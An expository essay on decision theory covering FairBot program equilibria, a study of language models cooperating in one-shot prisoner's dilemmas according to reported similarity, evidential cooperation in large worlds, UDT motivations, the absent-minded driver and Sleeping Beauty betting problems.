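*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to show that two FairBots will cooperate. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

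1. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
2. The proof system can establish step 1 by examining FairBot's code.
3. According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that P is true if it is provable, then it can prove P.
4. So a proof of P exists. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

A real program can't search forever, so Duclaux and colleagues discuss a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, such a program cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return, so nobody can exploit it.

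None of this requires a new theory of rationality. Suppose a causal decision theorist expects the other player to submit FairBot. If she submits a program that always defects, FairBot will read it and defect, and she will get $1,000. If she submits FairBot too, she will get $1,000,000. Her choice of program causes the other program's behaviour, so CDT recommends FairBot. The twins in separate rooms have no such causal link, so FairBot's success is no evidence that they should cooperate.

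The program also works as a commitment for the player who submits it. If she could change her mind once FairBot had cooperated, she would prefer to defect. FairBot cooperates only because it can prove that her program won't defect. Like the causal decision theorist who binds herself before a brain scan, she gains because other people can respond to her commitment.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than defect, so two such programs also form a program equilibrium. Analysing code is also difficult in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), it was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

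### What language models do

Large language models are natural candidates for the twin argument because many copies of the same model may interact with one another. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested how nine models respond to information about similarity. Each model played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after reading how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers collected ten answers for each condition. When they ran the game without mentioning similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

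Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, and was lower at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The models' written reasoning resembles philosophers' arguments. They nearly always wrote that they were trying to maximise their own payoff. As the score rose, they appealed more often to something like Hofstadter's superrationality. Some treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice and used it to calculate an expected value. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't control, as a causal decision theorist would.

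Kundu and colleagues then told the models what the scores supposedly measured. Of the ten measures, seven were existing tests on subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality, expert knowledge and Newcomb-like problems, one was a purpose-built test of behaviour in a similar prisoner's dilemma, and two were random sequences of coin tosses and die rolls. The source of the score made little difference. Only two of the five models in this part of the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, recognised that matching coin tosses or die rolls were uninformative, and even these two sometimes cooperated when the supposed similarity was 100%.

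The researchers also used four of the tests to calculate real similarity scores for pairs of models. One method measured how often their answers agreed. In the other, each model read its partner's answers and reasoning and judged how similar they were. The scores ranged from 62% to 99%, except for agreement on the expert knowledge test, which was much lower. When the models received agreement scores from that test, they defected almost every time. With agreement scores from the moral or personality tests, they mostly cooperated and achieved about 72% of the best possible result by the researchers' measure.

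So similarity scores can lead some models to cooperate, and the models benefit when both do. The experiment doesn't establish that cooperating was rational. If a model's partner was going to cooperate, the model would have earned more by defecting, so a causal decision theorist will say it made a mistake. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are unlikely to settle this question, because their account of similarity-based cooperation already assumes some evidential reasoning.

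The results don't show that the models were following EDT correctly either. Under EDT, a score matters only if it is evidence about what the other player will do, and matching coin tosses are not evidence of that. A model that cooperates because of them may just be responding to the word "similarity". But if the models' choices are in fact correlated, an evidential decision theorist should take that correlation into account, even if the models reason badly. She could use the experiment to help estimate how strong the correlation is, but not to decide whether such a correlation is a reason to act.

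### Distant reasoners

Some people extend the argument to reasoners the agent will never have contact with. A large enough universe may contain a vast number of them, with many different values. In a proposal called evidential cooperation in large worlds, the agent gives some weight to what these reasoners care about, because doing so is evidence that others who think like her will give some weight to what she cares about.

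Even a very weak correlation can matter if there are enough distant reasoners. Suppose that the agent gives up one unit of what she values by compromising. There are a trillion distant reasoners, each is 0.001 percentage points more likely to compromise if she does, and each one who compromises gains her a millionth of a unit. Her expected gain is then 10¹² × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶ = 10 units, ten times what she gives up.

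A causal decision theorist has no reason to take part, because nothing she does will affect the others. A follower of FDT should take part only if the others' choices depend on the same function as hers, which is hard to assess. An evidential decision theorist needs only a correlation between her choice and theirs, but she has almost no way to estimate it. Dai points out that humans can't inspect their own source code, so it is unclear how they should reason about such correlations even among people nearby.

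An agent's choice can also be correlated with the choices of people who want a different outcome. Neal gives the example of a conscientious voter who supports a liberal candidate, although most conscientious people support the conservative. Her decision to vote is evidence that other conscientious people will vote, but not evidence about anyone else. Since most of those people would vote for the conservative, EDT gives her a reason to stay at home. An agent who cooperates with distant reasoners therefore has to know which of them her choice is evidence about, and what they want.

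The proposal doesn't depend on updatelessness, because the correlation can give her a reason to compromise even if she updates on everything she has seen. But she might compromise differently if she were updateless, because much of her evidence that other reasoners share her values comes from her own observations. If she set those aside, she might give more weight to values unlike her own.

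## Reaching the same choices while still updating

An agent who updates may still have reasons to take one box, or even to pay a counterfactual mugger.

### Four motivations

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny asks what could lead a person who isn't already updateless to act as UDT recommends. He supposes that she starts with another theory, such as CDT or EDT, and that her preferences are about the world as a whole, not about which person in it she is.

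She might have committed earlier to whatever policies looked best at the time. But this gives her no reason to pay a mugger who reaches her before she has made any commitment.

She might instead care about worlds other than the one she observes. Suppose she thinks that a world where the mugger's coin landed heads also exists. Paying in her own world is evidence that her counterpart receives $10,000, so if she cares about both worlds equally, she should pay even after updating on everything she has seen, and she needs no earlier chance to commit. But a causal decision theorist can't use this reason, because her payment has no effect on the other world. Nesov also tried to exclude it with his stipulation about parallel worlds. It doesn't extend easily to a digit of pi that she has calculated either, since the digit is the same in every possible world, although the predictor may have bet on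 the opposite result in some of them.

A third reason to pay is that she may not be sure who she is. If the predictor simulates her to find out whether she would pay, she may be the simulation, and paying would then cause the real agent to get $10,000. A causal decision theorist can accept this reason. It requires a small change to the story, because a simulated agent is told that the coin landed tails even if it landed heads, and Nesov's predictor never lies.

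Finally, she might reject the other theories and adopt UDT directly. Stastny finds this most attractive as a way to avoid self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about which person, copy or moment one is. Philosophers disagree about how to form these beliefs, and some ways of forming them lead to sure losses when combined with certain decision theories. But an agent who adopts UDT has to find a prior and decide whether it should also cover mathematics.

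| Reason to act as UDT advises | Works without an earlier chance to commit | Works for a causal decision theorist | Covers a digit of pi she has calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier commitment | No | If it came before the prediction | If it came before the calculation |
| Caring about unobserved worlds | Yes | No | Generally not |
| Uncertainty about who she is | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Adopting UDT directly | Yes | Only by giving up CDT | Depends on the prior |

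Someone who cares about unobserved worlds can update and still pay, but she pays because of what she wants, and many people don't care about those worlds. Appealing to uncertainty about one's identity looks more promising for a causal decision theorist, since she can keep her theory, continue to update, and pay without having prepared for the predictor.

### Being the simulation

Neal's argument for one-boxing against a predictor who simulates people is of this kind. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* traces the idea to a 2005 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Neal gave the agent an even chance of being the simulation, but a much smaller chance is enough. If the probability that she is the simulation is s, one-boxing gains s × $1,000,000 on average and costs (1 − s) × $1,000, so it is better when s is above about 0.1%.

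The argument can also cover a fallible predictor. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide how to fill the opaque box. On heads, she fills it or leaves it empty at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. Her forecasts are right 75% of the time. Under the prior, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

An agent facing the boxes could be the real participant after heads, the real participant after tails, or the simulation after tails. Deciding how confident she should be in each raises the same question as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. "Halfers" hold that when Beauty wakes, she should still assign heads a probability of 1/2,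 because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" hold that she should assign it 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

With the fallible predictor, a halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation and a thirder assigns 1/3. The expected value of one-boxing is then higher than that of two-boxing by $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder, so both take one box under CDT.

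The obvious weakness is that many predictors don't simulate anyone. If a predictor reads the agent's genes or asks where she grew up, there is no simulated agent she might be. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that she could still identify with the prediction, because she should treat anything that behaves exactly as she does as a copy of herself. That seems implausible when the prediction is just a written note.

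Simulations can also be too crude to choose as the real agent would, since Stastny points out that fully simulating something as complex as a superintelligent AI would take a lot of computation. Or the predictor might change the simulation's values. To learn whether an agent that wants paperclips would pay, she could simulate one that reasons the same way but wants staplers. Neither would care about helping the other, and the real agent could tell from its own desires that it wasn't the simulation.

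Even a trivial difference between two agents can remove an agent's uncertainty about who she is. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each can look down and see which twin she is. She then has no such uncertainty to reason from, although the twins' choices are as closely correlated as before.

### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists had already studied how self-locating beliefs affect choice in problems without predictors. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches the second he won't remember having passed the first.

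If he plans to leave at any exit he sees, he gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of getting home is p(1 − p) and the chance of reaching the motel is p², so

Value of the plan = 4 × p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The best value of p is 2/3, which gives 4/3.

Suppose he adopts this plan, sets off and comes to an exit. If he made the trip many times, he would see the first exit every time and the second exit on two trips out of three. Three-fifths of the exits he saw would therefore be first exits, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first one now. He then reconsiders his whole policy. If he continues with probability q at this exit and at any later one, he expects

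3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²

The driver's expected payoff is highest, at 1.8, when q, his probability of continuing, is 1/3. Sticking to the plan gives only 1.6, so he abandons it. Yet a driver who had planned from the start to continue with probability 1/3 would average 1.

The driver has none of the usual reasons to change his plan. His tastes are the same as they were in the bar, and he knew then that he would reach an exit. He seems to go wrong by judging a new policy with beliefs that depend on the old one. He thinks there is a 2/5 chance that he is at the second exit, but he would reach that exit less often under the policy he now prefers. If he adopted that policy, his beliefs would change and he would want to revise it again. The revisions settle only when his probability of driving on is 4/9, a plan worth about 1.19 when judged from the bar.

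He can avoid this by reconsidering only what to do at the exit in front of him. Suppose he still gives 3/5 to being at the first exit, and takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one, whichever that is. Then

Leave now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to change his plan. No other probability is stable, because leaving would look better if he expected to continue more often, and continuing would look better if he expected to continue less often.

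Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "modified multiself" approach because it treats the driver at each exit as a separate decision-maker. They prove that it permits the best plan in every decision problem, provided that the agent forms his beliefs by the same long-run frequencies. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), think it is the correct approach and that there was never a paradox. A driver at one exit can determine what he does there but not what he does at the other.

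Aumann and his colleagues hold fixed whatever the driver can't affect from where he is, as a causal decision theorist would. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that this assumption is plausible but not the only one. The driver will face exactly the same situation at both exits, so they ask why he shouldn't treat a change of mind at one as evidence about what he does at the other. Their disagreement is another case of the dispute between CDT and EDT.

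Even without predictors, the result depends on the assumption that if the driver can't tell the second exit from the first, he can't tell the first from the second either. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops this kind of assumption and gives a case where the best plan is no longer optimal when the time comes to act.

### When causal reasoning permits the best policy

Cooper and his colleagues tried to extend Piccione and Rubinstein's result to predictors and imperfect twins. In their framework, the agent's policy is a set of probabilities for her acts, and a "dependence function" specifies how each predictor or twin behaves given that policy. They asked whether the agent can hold self-locating beliefs under which CDT permits the policy with the highest prior expected value, calculated evidentially. If everything that depends on her is an exact copy, the answer is already yes,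 because she, like the driver, can reason as a thirder and hold the other copies' behaviour fixed.

The next easiest case is a predictor who behaves as though she ran a fixed number of simulations of the agent and responded to what they did. Cooper and colleagues prove that the agent can then treat herself as possibly one of those simulations, and that CDT permits the best policy. This case requires the dependence function to be a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. If the function is only continuous, the agent can approximate it by imagining more and more simulations. Some sequence of policies that CDT permits in the approximate problems will then approach the set of best policies for the real problem.

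The most general of their positive theorems doesn't require simulations, but it does require the dependence function to be differentiable, which means that a very small change in the agent's policy has a roughly proportional effect on the others' behaviour. The agent divides her confidence among the positions of everyone whose behaviour depends on hers, giving more weight to those whose behaviour is more sensitive to her policy. She also needs a rule that translates her act into theirs if she is in one of those positions. With these beliefs, CDT always permits the best policy.

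These are probably not beliefs in the ordinary sense. Infinitely many sets of weights would work equally well, and nothing the agent observes favours one set over another. Cooper and his colleagues wanted beliefs that would justify good policies, but someone who doubts that she could be a forecast probably won't be persuaded by learning that assuming she might be one would justify a good policy.

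They also prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs work in every problem. They count beliefs as reasonable if they meet two conditions. First, if an exact copy of the agent has some chance of existing, she must give some probability to being that copy and must think that choosing an act would make the copy more likely to perform it. Second, she must give no probability to being in a situation that could not arise under her policy.

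A version of Newcomb's problem with two predictors illustrates how this can fail. Each predictor forecasts one-boxing if the agent is certain to take one box, and two-boxing otherwise. The opaque box is empty if both forecast two-boxing, and otherwise contains $1,000,000. The best policy is to take one box for certain, which pays $1,000,000, while any other policy pays at most $1,000. But suppose an agent following the best policy is unsure whether she is the real participant or one of the forecasts. If she is one of the forecasts, changing her choice would make no difference, since the other forecast would still ensure that the box is filled. If she is the real participant, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. She must give some probability to being the real participant, so under CDT she should take both. The dependence functions here jump when her policy changes slightly, which the positive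 theorems rule out.

Even when the theorems apply, they show only that CDT permits the best policy, not that CDT requires it. CDT with these beliefs permits every policy from which no slight shift towards another act would increase the prior value to first order. The best policy meets this condition, but worse ones may too.

In an example from the paper, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who decides twice and forgets the first decision before making the second. Theodora counts as defecting if she defects either time. Dorothea gets 3 if both sisters cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Each time, Theodora behaves as though she had simulated Dorothea three times and then, with probability 5/6, done what most of the simulations did. Dorothea reasons as a thirder, so she assigns probability 6/7 to being one of these six simulations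 and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Value by the prior | Permitted by CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 36% | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 88% | 2.19 | Yes |
| 100% | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, but CDT also permits the worst policy, cooperating about 36% of the time, and it permits her always to defect. If she expects all the simulations to defect, she thinks a single cooperating simulation would be outvoted, so cooperating can only hurt her.

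An updateless agent has to choose the 88% policy. A causal decision theorist could add a rule to choose whichever permitted policy has the highest prior value. But if she is willing to rank policies by the prior, it isn't clear why she needs the self-locating beliefs.

### Counting the same correlation twice

Evidential decision theorists have a different problem with self-locating beliefs. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, supposes that every time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. All the money goes to a cause that she supports on both days. If her policy is to buy at a price of £x, she gains 2(1 − x) after tails, because she buys twice, and loses x after heads. By the prior, the policy is worth

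1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 1.5x

She should therefore pay up to two-thirds of a pound. How much she will actually pay after waking depends on both her decision theory and her self-locating beliefs.

| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | £0.50 | £0.67 |
| EDT | £0.67 | £0.80 |

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains why two of the combinations agree. A thirder makes tails twice as likely relative to heads because Beauty wakes twice. An evidential decision theorist doubles the payoff after tails because buying now is evidence that she also buys on the other day. Either adjustment alone gives the right price. An evidential thirder makes both, and values the coupon at

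2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x

This is positive for any price below £0.80. At £0.75 she buys, although her expected loss under the prior is 12.5 pence.

Something similar can happen to the absent-minded driver. If he treats his choice as settling what he does at both exits, and gives extra weight to trips on which he sees both, he should continue with a probability of about 0.53. By the prior, that plan is worth about 1.28, compared with 1.33 for the best plan. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reach the same figure by another route and defend it. They argue that on seeing an exit, the driver learns that he hasn't already turned off, so he can reasonably revise his plan. They also show that, within their model, a driver who updates in any other way will accept bets that together are certain to lose him money. But in that argument he considers only the bet in front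 of him and ignores the identical bet at the other exit. He therefore bets as a causal decision theorist would, but drives as though one choice settled both exits.

Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that evidential decision theorists who are halfers are safe from sure losses as long as Beauty has the same information every time she wakes, and that the same is true of causal decision theorists who are thirders. Conitzer found a case in which her information varies and being a halfer no longer protects an evidential decision theorist from a sure loss.

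In his version, Beauty wakes on both days, again without remembering any earlier awakening. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Then, each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land.

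She accepts the first bet because it gains 1 on average. Now suppose she wakes in a white room. The sequence of rooms could be white then grey, white then black, or black then white. Halfers and thirders agree that these are equally likely. If she follows EDT, she takes accepting the second bet as strong evidence that she would also accept it in a black room, since the two situations are symmetrical. She therefore expects to gain 9 twice if Tuesday's room isn't grey:

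2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

So she accepts. A causal decision theorist declines, because she counts only the bet in front of her, which is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2. An updateless agent also declines, because a policy of accepting the second bet is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 under the prior.

Conitzer traces the evidential decision theorist's mistake to a biased sample. The theorist counts the bets she would win in black rooms but not the ones she would lose. A bet in a black room loses only if the sequence is black then grey, and she has ruled that out because her own room is white. Halfing and thirding give the same probabilities here, so choosing between them can't help her.

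### Deciding without self-locating beliefs

In Armstrong's own solution, anthropic decision theory, Beauty uses only the probability that someone outside the experiment would assign to each possible world, her utilities, and the fact that her copies will decide as she does. She avoids double counting because she doesn't estimate the probability of tails after waking, so the second awakening counts only once, in the payoff after tails. For the coupon, this gives the same calculation as the prior value of the policy, so she pays up to £0.67. The absent-minded driver can likewise maximise 4p − 3p² whenever he comes to an exit, without estimating which exit it is.

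How much Beauty should pay also depends on whom she cares about. If she treats herself on each day as a different person and wants to maximise their average wealth, she counts the gain after tails once, as 1 − x, and pays only up to £0.50. A thirder or a halfer might therefore take her choice as support for their own view, when it reflects her values. Armstrong considers this a reason to doubt that probability is the right tool for such problems.

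Armstrong first justifies the calculation by arguing that on Sunday, Beauty would want to commit to paying up to £0.67. But in another version of the problem, nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment, and a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails. For this version, he relies on the principle that agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide alike however they came to face them. A causal decision theorist who thinks only actual commitments matter can reject that principle.

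Armstrong uses what he calls "self-confirming linkings" to extend the theory to agents who are not identical. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents can make, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make choices that fit it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the belief that both players will make the same choice is self-confirming, because players who share it both cooperate. The belief that they will make opposite choices is not, because players who share it both defect. Unlike a causal decision theorist, an agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. Armstrong claims only that agents who follow his theory can obtain certain gains, not that the theory is ideal. When the agents differ, they also need an agreed way to divide those gains, which the theory doesn't provide.

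Armstrong describes anthropic decision theory as a version of UDT for problems about self-location, so it reaches the favoured choices by giving up one kind of updating. One of Stastny's readers doubted that an agent can avoid self-locating beliefs altogether, because to judge which kind of world she lives in, she has to consider how likely she would be to find herself existing in each. Anthropic decision theory determines what Beauty should pay for the coupon, but not how confident she should be that the coin landed tails.
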